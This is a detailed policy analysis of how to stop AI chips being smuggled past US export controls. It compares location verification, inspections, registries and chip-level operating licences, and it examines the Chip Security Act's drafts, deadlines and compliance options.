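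The incentive to smuggle also tends to grow over time. CNAS (2023) pointed out that the export rules then in force set a fixed limit on the performance of chips sold to China, while chips sold elsewhere kept improving.

### Super Micro and Megaspeed

Two cases account for about 89% of the computing power on Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. The larger case involves the three men affiliated with the server builder Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that they diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. Epoch AI estimates that those servers held about 80,000 chips. The indictment alleges that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, and prosecutors say brokers sent most of the front company's orders there. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that most of the cases on its list had not been proven in court.

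The alleged scheme included deceiving inspectors with non-working replicas that carried copied serial numbers. One defendant also allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the visit. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check the credentials of everyone who meets them against a list sent in advance, test whether the machines run, and examine the labels for signs of tampering.

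A delay check would have been harder to fool this way. However good the labels were, a server that doesn't work cannot sign a random number, so the landmarks would have received no replies. The front company could still have said that it had not installed the servers yet, and someone would have had to decide how long to accept that explanation. Inspecting the building might have resolved the question sooner, since prosecutors say the company had no room to store or use what it was buying.

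The other large case involves Megaspeed, a cloud provider based in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, since it was founded in 2023. When Nvidia catalogued Megaspeed's equipment, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The other 50,000 or so could have been in storage or at a site that Nvidia did not count, so the gap does not prove smuggling. Epoch AI's model allows that none of them went to China.

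A delay check would have worked well in Megaspeed's case. Every GPU that responded from Malaysia would have reduced the number in doubt, and if Megaspeed was innocent, it could have cleared up much of the suspicion in a day by switching its machines on.

Smaller operations use other routes. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and trade data to trace purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. The smallest entry on Epoch AI's list involves six chips. Big schemes may dominate the list partly because they attract more attention. Even so, a check that exposed only large diversions could remove much of the supply. Feldgoise told Tavenner that enforcement should aim to disrupt large smuggling rings because stopping all smuggling would be impossible.

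### What CSET found

CSET's researchers compared five families of methods:

- physical inspections
- mail-in inspections, in which the owner sends a chip to the inspector
- video inspections
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, by satellite, by the networks a chip connects to, or by signal delay

Only physical inspections and delay checks met CSET's four criteria of verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Some of the other methods fell short on security and also on accuracy or verifiability.

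To choose between the two methods that passed, CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks in the simulations. CSET therefore recommends a delay-based system supplemented by a small number of inspections.

A result that holds in every scenario probably doesn't depend much on the values the researchers varied, such as prices or quantities, but it could still depend on assumptions that all the scenarios shared. For example, if the model overestimated how often legitimate chips respond to location checks, running it 10 million times would not reveal the mistake.

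CSET expects location verification to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but says the method has "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. One is accuracy. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives CSET's figure as about 20 miles (32 km) at best, which is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart. The check also can't show who is using a chip, which matters when customers rent computing power from abroad. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the extra costs could deter some smuggling, but that the amount was "unknowable".

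A chip could sign its replies with ordinary software, which is the cheapest and least secure option, or with dedicated hardware, which is the most secure but would help only with chips not yet built. CSET recommends firmware as a compromise, according to Mark Dalton's critical analysis for the R Street Institute, *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*. Some controlled chips lack the protected processing area that this approach needs.

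CSET advises BIS to let each company choose its own method at first, then decide after a trial period whether to require a particular one. A trial makes sense because nobody has published results from location checks on a large fleet of AI chips. It would also show how often chips that haven't been smuggled fail to respond, which affects how useful the checks are.

### Inspections, cameras and returned chips

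Avellar and Grunewald looked for methods that BIS, exporters or accredited auditors could introduce within about a year. The table shows their ratings of the methods that check where chips are.

| Method | Effectiveness | Intrusion on the owner | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Little | Sellers can forge documents |
| On-site inspection | High | Considerable | Needs a lot of staff and travel |
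| Fixed cameras | Medium | Moderate, mostly during installation | An owner could substitute a false video feed |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Moderate | An owner could substitute a false video feed |
| Random return requests | High | Moderate | Needs a registry and trained staff abroad |
| Delay-based location verification | High | Little | Cannot locate a chip before installation |

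Inspections still have an advantage over messages to a chip, because an inspector can notice things that nobody thought to ask about. But they can give false confidence if inspectors visit only the places they are told about. Avellar and Grunewald cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which relied heavily on inspecting known facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began to consider everything it knew about a country's nuclear capabilities.

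Video inspection costs less than a visit, but AI can now generate a convincing live feed of a data centre that doesn't exist. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors make unpredictable requests during a video call, such as asking staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code. Fixed cameras could watch one another, so that anyone who interfered with one would appear on another. These precautions make deception harder, but the owner still controls the building and usually the internet connection, so a medium rating seems right.

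CSET rejected mail-in inspections of chips as insufficiently secure, while Avellar and Grunewald give random return requests their highest rating. The judgments may differ because the return scheme's 48-hour deadline and random choice of chips leave little time to prepare a substitute, and because trained staff could switch on each chip they receive and have it sign a message.

The requests would not disrupt honest owners much, because data centres already replace faulty chips and BIS could lend them spares while it examined the originals. The work would fall mainly on embassies and trade offices, which would need secure storage and people who can recognise a fake. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. Examining requested chips seems the best addition to delay checks, because it tests whether the chip itself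 is there and not merely its key.

### Why every method needs a registry

A chip registry records each chip's serial number, its owner and where it should be. Without one, a landmark in Singapore might receive 80,000 valid replies from a company's chips, and its operator would have no way of knowing that the company had bought 130,000. An inspector checking chips in person has the same problem if their list of chips is wrong.

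BIS does not have a record of how many chips each company currently has. Avellar and Grunewald explain that licence applications and export filings show how many chips a company has received over time, but not how many it still has. General record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs either. Data centres in one BIS programme that approves trusted customers in advance must keep these logs and report twice a year. BIS could extend this requirement to other buyers.

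Resales are the hardest sales to record. Many chips reach customers through a scattered network of small resellers. Foreign resellers are subject to US export rules, but BIS may not be able to inspect their books without help from their governments. A registry would therefore be less accurate for later sales, where diversion is more likely, than for the first.

A registry could also change companies' legal responsibilities. Under current rules, Nvidia and the server builders are generally not liable for what happens after a resale unless they know that the reseller intends to divert the chips. They must ask questions if they see warning signs, and they may not deliberately avoid finding out. If a manufacturer ran the location checks, an alert that 5,000 of a customer's chips had vanished would very likely count as a warning sign. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to prefer that someone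 else receive the alerts.

### What the checks would cost

Citing IAPS's 2024 report, Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of delay checks at under $1 million for developing the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. In the same report, IAPS estimated that a software-only scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That lower total may not include a full landmark network, so a regulator should plan for the higher estimate.

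CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial" and considers networks of 39 to 500 landmark servers. If a 500-server network cost $12.5 million a year, that would be $25,000 a year per server, which would have to cover both rent and protection.

Inspections may be cheaper than their reputation suggests. Grunewald estimates in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, if inspectors visited larger sites more often. That would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase price.

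The estimate works out at about $3,000 a visit. A local auditor might do a routine inspection for that, but probably not one thorough enough to expose a staged data centre. Grunewald calls the estimate an upper bound because auditors would compete to find cheaper methods. Competition could also lead them to inspect less thoroughly, especially since the importer would choose and pay the auditor. BIS would have to check the auditors' work and be willing to disqualify careless ones.

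On these figures, inspecting a million chips would cost no more than running a landmark network, so the two methods look closer in cost than CSET found. But inspecting 10 million chips at the same rate would cost about $25 million a year, while the same landmarks could serve most of the additional chips. Delay checks would become clearly cheaper somewhere between one and five million chips, depending on what the landmarks cost. CSET also expects delay checks to scale better.

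None of these estimates includes everything that companies might lose. Industry groups, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, told Congress that tracking requirements could "come at too great a cost", according to Transformer, which also reports Nvidia's concern that foreign customers would lose trust in its products. The direct costs are too small to support that objection. For a million chips at about $50,000 each, $12.5 million a year is 0.025% of the purchase price, and Nvidia gives customers its own location software for free, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Lost sales could cost far more but are much harder to predict.

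Data-centre chips have a protected area that keeps a customer's data safe even from the cloud company that owns the machine. Dalton warns that letting this area answer network messages for location checks could give attackers a way in and defeat its purpose. The R Street Institute analysis is right that any new code there needs careful testing. But a program that can only sign a random number exposes much less than a general network connection would, so the danger depends on how tightly the manufacturer limits what the program can do.

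Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price or more. On servers that the manufacturer sells for $100 million, that markup leaves at least $50 million to cover shipping, bribes, shell companies and profit. To deter smugglers, a location check has to create a real chance that they will lose their supplier or go to prison, because adding a few hundred thousand dollars to their expenses will not be enough.

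### When most silent chips are honest

Suppose a regulator tracks 1 million exported chips, and smugglers have diverted 50,000 of them, all of which stop responding to location checks. Another 95,000 chips, 10% of those that were not diverted, also do not respond because they are in storage, under repair or cut off by a network problem. Only 34% of the 145,000 unresponsive chips would then be diverted ones.

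A silent chip is still about seven times as likely to be diverted as a chip picked at random from the whole million, so the check is useful. But it produces 145,000 leads, far more than BIS can investigate. BIS conducts about 1,500 checks on foreign customers a year, across every kind of product it controls, and has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, according to Grunewald. If each check resolved the case of one chip, and BIS checked only silent chips for a year, it would find about 520 of the 50,000 diverted chips.

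Investigators can do much better by looking at each owner's share of silent chips instead of at individual chips. An honest company with 1,000 chips would typically have about 100 silent ones. If 900 are silent, someone should visit, though there may be an innocent explanation, such as a new data centre that has no electricity yet. If the 50,000 diverted chips went to 50 buyers, BIS could visit them all in a few weeks at its usual rate of checks. If they went to 5,000 buyers with ten chips each, visiting them all would take more than three years. But smugglers would have to set up and run those thousands of buyers, which would make smuggling slower and more expensive.

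The share of undiverted chips that stop responding to location checks matters as much as the number of investigators. The next table varies only that share and keeps the number of diverted chips at 50,000.

| Honest chips that are silent | All silent chips | Share of silent chips that are diverted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 59,500 | 84% |
| 5% | 97,500 | 51% |
| 10% | 145,000 | 34% |
| 20% | 240,000 | 21% |

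Reducing the share of honest owners' chips that fail to respond from 10% to 1% would spare investigators 85,500 false leads without hiring anyone. Much of the work needed to do this is routine administration. Owners could report in advance that they were storing or repairing chips, and the system could send a reminder before it raised an alarm. BIS would still need to test some of these reports because smugglers would file false ones.

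The budget must also cover follow-up investigations. At $3,000 a visit, checking 1,000 suspicious owners would cost $3 million, more than the lowest estimate for a year of landmark servers. Difficult investigations would cost far more. A government that funded the servers but not the investigators could identify many missing chips fairly accurately but would recover few of them.

Grunewald's accredited private auditors could provide the staff for visits and refer suspected violations to BIS, which would keep the power to punish. BIS would need about three people for two to five months to start the programme and six to 14 to run it, though he describes this estimate as highly uncertain. This is more realistic than expecting BIS to hire hundreds of inspectors, as long as BIS keeps enough staff to investigate the auditors' referrals.

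### Chips the checks would miss

Delay checks do not show where a chip is between the factory and the data centre. If the allegations in the Super Micro case are true, most of the servers disappeared during this period. Documents can fill part of the gap. Avellar and Grunewald propose that auditors compare the licence with the carrier's tracking data, the shipping documents and the warehouse's record of what arrived. Smugglers do not always prepare these papers carefully. Chinese sellers told reporters they had labelled shipments as tea or toys, according to CNAS.

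If a chip never connects to a landmark, the registry can show only who last lawfully owned it. That owner may be a distributor with good records or a shell company that has already closed.

Owners of chips already in use would have to install new firmware. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia's location tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs but supports signed proof of identity only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Epoch AI estimates that about 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s or H200s, from the generation before Blackwell, and that Blackwell chips made up roughly half of those smuggled in 2025. Roughly two-thirds of the chips smuggled in those two years would therefore be too old for the tool to verify, even if their owners cooperated.

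A registry could still help investigators trace the companies that sold those older chips, if the sellers' records survive. The chips themselves will gradually matter less. If chips age as quickly as Petrie and Aarne estimate, those smuggled in 2024 will stop being useful for the most advanced AI development by about 2028, and those smuggled in 2025 about a year later.

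## Should a chip stop working outside its permitted area?

A location check can show that a chip is missing, but the chip keeps working until somebody finds and seizes it. Some researchers therefore want AI chips to enforce the rules themselves. DJI's drones used a built-in map to enforce flight restrictions until the company replaced the locks with warnings. An AI chip can't reliably determine its own location, so most proposals would require it to have outside permission to keep working.

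### How offline licensing works

Under offline licensing, a chip needs a digital permit that runs out, and it slows down or stops without a valid one. CNAS calls this permit an operating licence, to be distinguished from the export licence that BIS grants to a seller. Petrie's 2024 firmware design works in four steps:

1. The owner sends the regulator the identity number of each chip and asks for operating licences.
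2. If the regulator approves, it signs a small file for each chip, stating how many clock cycles (the ticks that pace a processor's work) the chip may run.
3. The chip checks the signature and rejects any licence that it has already used or that belongs to another chip.
4. The chip counts down its allowance as it works. At zero it stops and looks for another licence.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. A chip running at two billion cycles a second would use that up in just under six days.

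The owner can deliver the file by hand, so the scheme also suits data centres that keep their chips off the internet. Nobody has to send a signal to turn a chip off. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* compares this to a dead man's switch and explains that a regulator could not reliably send an "off" signal to a disconnected chip in an unknown place.

Location matters only when the regulator decides whether to renew a chip's license. The regulator could require each chip to pass a timing check first, or refuse to license chips that an inspector could not find.

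CNAS and RAND, another think tank, both proposed such licences in January 2024. RAND's version would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Intel On Demand, a commercial precedent, requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain features of a processor. But those licences cover only extras, while an AI chip's owner could lose the use of the whole product.

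The chip needs a meter that is hard to tamper with, a permanent identity number, firmware that accepts only signed updates, and memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Nvidia's H100 appears to have most of these features already. Petrie could not tell how much secure memory the H100 has left for recording used licences, but thinks a typical chip might have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If a chip had 100 spare bits and each licence used one, each licence would have to last about 18 days for the chip to run for five years.

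Petrie estimated that engineers could build a basic firmware version in three months and a sturdier one in six. CNAS allowed 18 months to four years for hardware that could withstand serious tampering. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classed off-switches built into chips as needing research and development.

### The case for a lock

A lock can disable a chip without an investigation. In the earlier example of 50,000 diverted chips that had stopped responding, BIS could investigate only about 1,500 cases a year. With offline licensing, all 50,000 would stop working when their licences ran out, whether or not BIS found them.

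Licensing would also work on chips kept offline, which can avoid a landmark server's checks but would still need new licences to run. It would work on chips stolen between the factory and the data centre too. In the design with security blocks built into the chip, the allowance starts at zero whenever the power comes on, so a chip stolen from a crate would not run without a licence.

The resale price should fall too. Smuggled chips fetch high prices because buyers expect to use them for years. Few people would pay as much for a chip whose licence expires in six days, unless the seller could promise a steady supply of new licences.

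A smuggler might be able to make that promise. Petrie notes that smuggled chips would need false licence applications, and a front company willing to show inspectors a room of replicas would presumably file those too. But the smuggler would have to keep up the deception for as long as the customer used the chips, which is much harder than fooling one inspector once. The lock adds little protection if the regulator renews licences without checking anything.

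### How many honest chips would stop?

Suppose a regulator checks 1 million chips every day, all of them inside their permitted area, and one check in 10,000 wrongly fails. No published test of AI chips has demonstrated an error rate that low. A lock that stops every chip that fails would still wrongly shut down 100 chips a day, which adds up to 36,500 shutdowns a year.

Disabling some chips would also disrupt work on many others. A large training run divides its work among thousands of processors. At each step, every chip calculates its share of an update to the model, and the chips combine their results before starting the next step. When one chip stops, the others usually have to wait for its share. The operator then has to replace the stopped chip and restart from the last saved copy of the model, losing any work done since.

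A run on 100,000 chips would have ten of these false stops a day, or one every 2 hours and 24 minutes. If each took half an hour to fix, the run would lose five hours a day. Operators already plan for broken hardware, but the American supercomputing centre mentioned earlier replaced only about 0.45% of its GPUs a year because of faults. False alarms would stop 3.65% of chips a year, about eight times that rate.

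Slowing a chip instead of stopping it would not help much in this case. If one chip ran at 1% of its normal speed, the rest would spend most of their time waiting for it.

A grace period, which lets a chip keep working for a while after it fails a check, is the best reply to this objection. Suppose 100 compliant chips start failing checks each day because of network faults, and half of those still failing recover by each following day. The table shows how a longer grace period reduces the number that stop working.

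| Failed daily checks in a row before a chip stops | Honest chips that stop | Extra time for a diverted chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 a day | None |
| 2 | 50 a day | 1 day |
| 7 | About 1.6 a day | 6 days |
| 14 | About one every 12 weeks | 13 days |

A leading AI chip stays useful for advanced development for roughly three years, so two extra weeks give a smuggler little benefit. They do give an honest owner time to notice the problem and call the regulator. That would also shift much of the work from investigators to owners, who have a strong reason to do it promptly.

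Long grace periods are less suitable in an emergency. Petrie also wants regulators to be able to withhold licences if somebody discovers dangerous capabilities in a new AI system, and two weeks could then be far too long. His design lets a chip store several licences to avoid interruptions, but an owner could save them up to keep the chip running through a halt. He suggests that regulators issue more licences only after getting proof that the chip has used its old ones.

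The table also leaves out failures that affect many chips at once. If the regulator's servers broke down, no chip could get a new licence until someone repaired them. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. For ordinary export control, licences lasting several weeks would be safer and would still make smuggled chips hard to sell.

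### Would a lock give attackers a new target?

Nvidia rejects the whole idea. In an August 2025 statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote that the company's GPUs do not and should not have kill switches. He called such controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and compared them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. He also pointed out that Nvidia's GPUs run in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems as well as data centres.

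Reber's main historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It gave the government a way to read users' encrypted messages, and researchers soon found serious flaws in it. The comparison is imperfect because an operating licence would not expose anybody's data, but both designs give an outsider power over someone else's machine, and that power becomes dangerous if the wrong person obtains it.

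Some of Nvidia's criticism applies only to secret controls. A manufacturer could tell buyers about a licence requirement before they paid, and independent researchers could examine the design. CNAS would also limit these mechanisms mainly to the data-centre chips that export controls cover, which would exclude many of the devices on Nvidia's list.

The danger from a central point of control remains. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* acknowledges that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the signing keys would permanently disable the chips. An attacker who stole the keys could license every smuggled chip. The paper proposes backing up the keys in several places, using separate keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several independent parties to sign each licence.

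Under shared control, requiring more signatures protects better against theft but makes the chips easier to shut down. If six of nine regulators had to sign, a thief would need six keys instead of one, but any four regulators could stop the chips by refusing to sign. An attack that disabled four of them would have the same effect.

Manufacturers already hold firmware keys that could do great damage in the wrong hands. Licensing would add to the risk because owners, who can refuse a suspicious update, would have to keep renewing their licences to keep their chips running. An attacker could disable the chips without breaking into them, by interrupting the supply of licences for longer than the grace period.

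### China's questions to Nvidia

Nvidia was also defending its sales. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain what the regulator called "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip designed to comply with US export limits. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, reports that the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts as saying Nvidia had mature technology for tracking its chips and disabling them remotely. The regulator also mentioned American lawmakers' calls for location tracking, although the Chip Security Act would not require a kill switch. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor that would allow remote control.

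The summons came about two weeks after the Trump administration allowed H20 sales to resume. On 12 August, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had been sending companies notices discouraging them from using the chip, most strongly for work related to the government or national security.

These events show how easily suspicion of a remote switch can erode trust in a supplier and become a reason to avoid it. Nvidia said it had never built such a switch, but its denial did not prevent the notices. The events are weaker evidence of how much a real switch would hurt a supplier, because China also wants to build up its own chipmakers and might have discouraged purchases anyway.

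The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, defending location checks that only report, replies that China cannot yet make enough chips to meet world demand. It adds that broad export bans also push buyers towards other suppliers. That second point applies to licensing too, because a Malaysian company that can't buy American chips at all has more reason to look elsewhere than one that can buy them with conditions.

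Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes using export limits to encourage security features on chips. Under US rules from January 2025, which the government has since withdrawn, companies in many countries could each receive up to 1,700 H100s or their equivalent a year without an export licence. The paper proposes cutting this to 200 in places with a high risk of smuggling, while keeping the higher limit for chips with approved security features. Location checks alone could qualify, as could a licence that the regulator can revoke. The paper opposes requiring every feature on every exported chip, because some still need years of research and a premature mandate could backfire.

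Other governments may object to the switch however good the terms are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes politics as the main obstacle to remote disablement, since many states would not accept one country having that much leverage over them. Researchers have suggested that several governments share control, but the survey found no detailed design for this.

### What happened with Starlink in Ukraine

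Users of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, depend on equipment that someone else can switch off. A Starlink terminal is useless without SpaceX's satellites, so the company can refuse service to particular places or terminals without building a lock into the device. An owner who altered the terminal's software would still need the satellites. AI chips can work without any such connection, so restricting them after a sale requires a lock in the chip.

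Russian forces had used Starlink at fixed positions in Ukraine since at least the end of 2023, and in December 2025 they began using it to guide drones on a large scale. *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* (Khimich, 2026) describes how a Starlink-controlled drone circled over Kyiv for several hours on 26 January 2026. Ukraine responded with speed restrictions and a list of approved terminals. Since 2 February, a terminal has worked in Ukraine only if it is on the list, which the government compiles and SpaceX enforces.

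The Ukrainian defence ministry said that the first approved terminals were working and that Russian ones had lost service, according to the computing magazine Компьютерное Обозрение's *Внесені в «білий список» Starlink працюють, а термінали росіян*. If that is right, SpaceX cut off equipment across a war zone without anyone having to find it. But according to Khimich's article, it later emerged that a Russian agent had registered more than 1,000 terminals. The agent only had to get the terminals onto the approved list, not defeat SpaceX's technology. Operating licences for AI chips would have the same weakness.

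Ukraine itself lost service overnight on 14 October, when SpaceX limited Ukrainian forces' terminals to 100 miles (160 km) per hour, disrupting several missions, according to NV's *SpaceX restricts Starlink use on Ukrainian military drones, disrupting missions* (2026). The limit affected Starshield, the military version of Starlink. It also hampered the drones that Ukraine uses to intercept Russian attack drones, according to Ravid's *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says* (2026).

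Nobody publicly accepted responsibility. *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (Banco and Slattery, 2026) cites sources who traced the order to the White House but did not say who gave it. Meduza's *Order to restrict Starlink's operations in Ukraine came from White House* (2026) adds that a senior official denied the order came from President Trump, while sources who spoke to Axios denied that the administration was involved. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX, said the US government owned and controlled the Starshield systems.

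Ukrainian media reported on 15 October that service had fully resumed. News outlets did not report until 24 October that the defence ministry had announced the speed restrictions were gone. By then, Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) had examined Ukraine's search for alternatives.

This is stronger evidence for the trust objection than China's complaint about the H20. Ukraine was a US partner using the service for its own defence, and it lost part of that service overnight without warning. A government deciding whether to build its hospitals' or army's AI systems on licensed American chips could reasonably expect the same treatment in a future dispute. Grace periods would reduce the disruption but would not change who had the final say.

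### Which chips might justify a lock?

The evidence does not support putting a location lock on every exported AI chip. Nobody has shown that the false-alarm rate would be low enough, and the events in Ukraine give even friendly buyers a good reason to refuse locked chips. Reporting-only checks avoid most of these problems, but they leave smuggled chips running.

The case for a lock is better for exports that BIS would otherwise refuse because the risk of diversion is high. The buyer could accept the lock to get the chips, or decline the offer. CNAS suggested a wider use, with early firmware licences as an extra precaution on exports already planned for places with a high risk of diversion. Licences should last several weeks, and the contract should state who can withhold them and on what grounds. The buyer would also need a quick way to appeal, because even if its own government held one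 of the signing keys, the other key holders could still refuse a licence.

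## What do lawmakers and chipmakers require?

As of 4 December 2026, no US law required location verification for AI chips. Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would make the Commerce Department require location checks or other safeguards for data-centre chips sent abroad. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would impose a narrower rule of its own, requiring its location software for non-US "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips.

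### From a separate bill to the defence package

Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, introduced the Act in the House of Representatives on 15 May 2025. The official record, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), lists four Democrats and three other Republicans as original sponsors. According to AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), a summary in a database of AI legislation, the House version directed Commerce to require location verification before a chip could be exported and obliged companies to report tampering or diversion.

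Later drafts gave companies other ways to comply. A July 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee accepted on-site audits. Huizenga's (2025) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, drafted in August, would have attached the Act to a larger bill, but the Act was still a separate bill when the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version on 26 March 2026.

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, Rehman (2026) finds that the committee's version sets much longer deadlines than the original. Rehman suspects that the chip industry pressed for them, but calls this an assumption. The text changed again in June, when Huizenga offered the Act as an addition to the House's annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

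| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic requirement due | 180 days after the Act becomes law | One year | One year |
| Companies report failed checks to BIS | Required | Required | Commerce may require it |
| First study of stronger protections due | One year | Two years | Two years |
| Commerce imposes stronger protections | Required | Optional | Optional |

Congress has passed the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers often attach measures that might not pass alone. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news story posted on Senator Banks' website, reported on 15 July that the Senate's version would include the Chip Security Act and two related bills. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would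 restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*.

Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first supported the chip bills on 3 December, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) noted. The next day, Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills in the defense bill and that Scott's was the last approval they needed. The final text, which negotiators expected to release within days, may differ from the June text, the most recent detailed version.

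### Which chips would the Act cover?

The United States gives each type of controlled product a classification number. The June text covers products under the numbers for advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them, and products that work in much the same way. Commerce would have to keep the definition limited to products designed or marketed for data centres. Gaming cards, CPUs and chips that mainly route network traffic would be exempt.

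The Act would not impose any requirements on chips inside the United States, so a smuggler could buy servers with no location check from an American reseller and secretly ship them abroad. Manufacturers could largely close this gap by putting the same firmware on every chip, which might also be simpler than maintaining two versions.

Chips already abroad would be only partly covered. The requirement applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A company in Malaysia that bought its chips in 2025 and keeps them would not have to add a check, although Commerce could still verify where the chips were.

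### Four ways to comply

Each covered chip would need a "chip security mechanism" that reliably shows whether someone has illegally diverted it to a destination of concern. A destination of concern is a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that Commerce names. A delay check would therefore only have to show that the chip is outside these countries, without finding its exact location.

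Despite its name, a mechanism doesn't have to be part of the chip. The June text lists four kinds.

| Mechanism | What it involves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination | The owner may know when the auditors are coming |
| Company certification | A US company, its subsidiary or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable periodically confirms that no chips are missing | Depends on honest and accurate records |
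| Delay-based location verification | A trusted landmark server times the chip's replies, using secure software or firmware | Cannot locate a chip that never connects |
| Another method or combination | Must show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip | Depends on how strictly Commerce applies the standard |

The bill calls company certification "attestation", meaning a statement by an organisation rather than the cryptographic proof that a chip produces. The US company behind the statement must also show that it keeps continuous control of the chips, including when they are repaired or thrown away. An American cloud company running its own data centre in Johor could probably meet this condition, but a distributor that resells chips to strangers could not.

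Commerce would decide which mechanisms to accept, and could vary its requirements by region and company. It might require delay checks from a new buyer in Thailand but accept certification from an established American company in Germany. This flexibility makes sense because the risk of diversion varies so much. But Commerce could also accept audits everywhere, and then the Act would not require any chip to respond to a landmark server.

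Rehman objects that the bill requires only "periodic" audits. An owner who knows the date of a visit can move incriminating equipment beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors make surprise visits as well as scheduled ones. Rehman is right about the wording, but nothing in the June text prevents Commerce from requiring short-notice visits in its regulations, and it should do so.

### When would the rules start?

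Suppose the president signed the June text into law on 20 December 2026. Commerce would then have these deadlines:

| Time limit | Latest date | What Commerce must do |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | 18 July 2027 | Tell Congress which mechanisms it plans to require |
| 270 days | 16 September 2027 | Publish draft regulations for comment |
| One year | 20 December 2027 | Issue the final rule and start requiring mechanisms |
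| Two years | 20 December 2028 | Finish its first study of stronger protections |

Commerce would repeat the study each year for three more years. After completing a study, it would have up to two years to require any stronger protections it thought appropriate, so the first ones might not arrive until December 2030.

Rehman thinks this is far too slow and wants Commerce to act well before the deadlines. The engineering does not seem to need a full year, since IAPS estimates that adding location checks to existing chips could take as little as six months. But it also takes time to write a regulation that works in dozens of countries, and the June text requires Commerce to consult the public and industry throughout. One year is defensible for the basic rule, but the wait for stronger protections is harder to defend, because a chip exported in early 2027 could be nearly obsolete before anyone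 was required to protect its key better.

Two limits could also weaken the basic requirement. It covers only techniques that were already feasible when the Act became law, and it applies only as far as it is consistent with the recommendations in Commerce's report to Congress. An unenthusiastic Commerce Department could therefore keep the requirement weak by recommending little. The standard in the March version was instead reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable".

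### Who would hear about a missing chip?

The March version would have required companies to inform BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a forbidden destination, even if there was no evidence of smuggling. Companies would first have had a reasonable time to repeat the check or repair the mechanism. They would also have had to report signs of tampering, such as an attempt to fake a chip's location.

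Under the June text, the final rule "may" include this duty but does not have to. Whether the checks help investigators could depend on that choice. If Commerce left the duty out, a company could discover that 900 of a customer's 1,000 chips had stopped responding and have no specific obligation under the Act to tell BIS. General export law would still forbid it from knowingly supplying smugglers, but the company would have less reason to look closely at the results.

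A practical argument for giving Commerce some choice is that many honest owners' chips would also stop responding, and individual reports on all of them would overwhelm BIS. Congress could make reporting mandatory but let Commerce set a threshold. Companies would then have to promptly report any owner with an unusual share of unresponsive chips, and could submit a regular summary of the rest.

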